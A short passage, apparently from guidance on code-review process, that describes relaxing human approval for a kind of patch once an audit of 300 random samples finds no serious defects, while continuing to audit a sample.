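For the remaining patches, a team can start with human approval and use audit results to decide when to drop it. If 300 randomly chosen patches of one kind, such as documentation fixes or small changes to internal tools, contain no serious defects, the true rate of serious defects for that kind is very likely below 1 percent. The team could then merge that kind automatically and keep auditing a sample, since a new model or a new kind of issue could change the rate.
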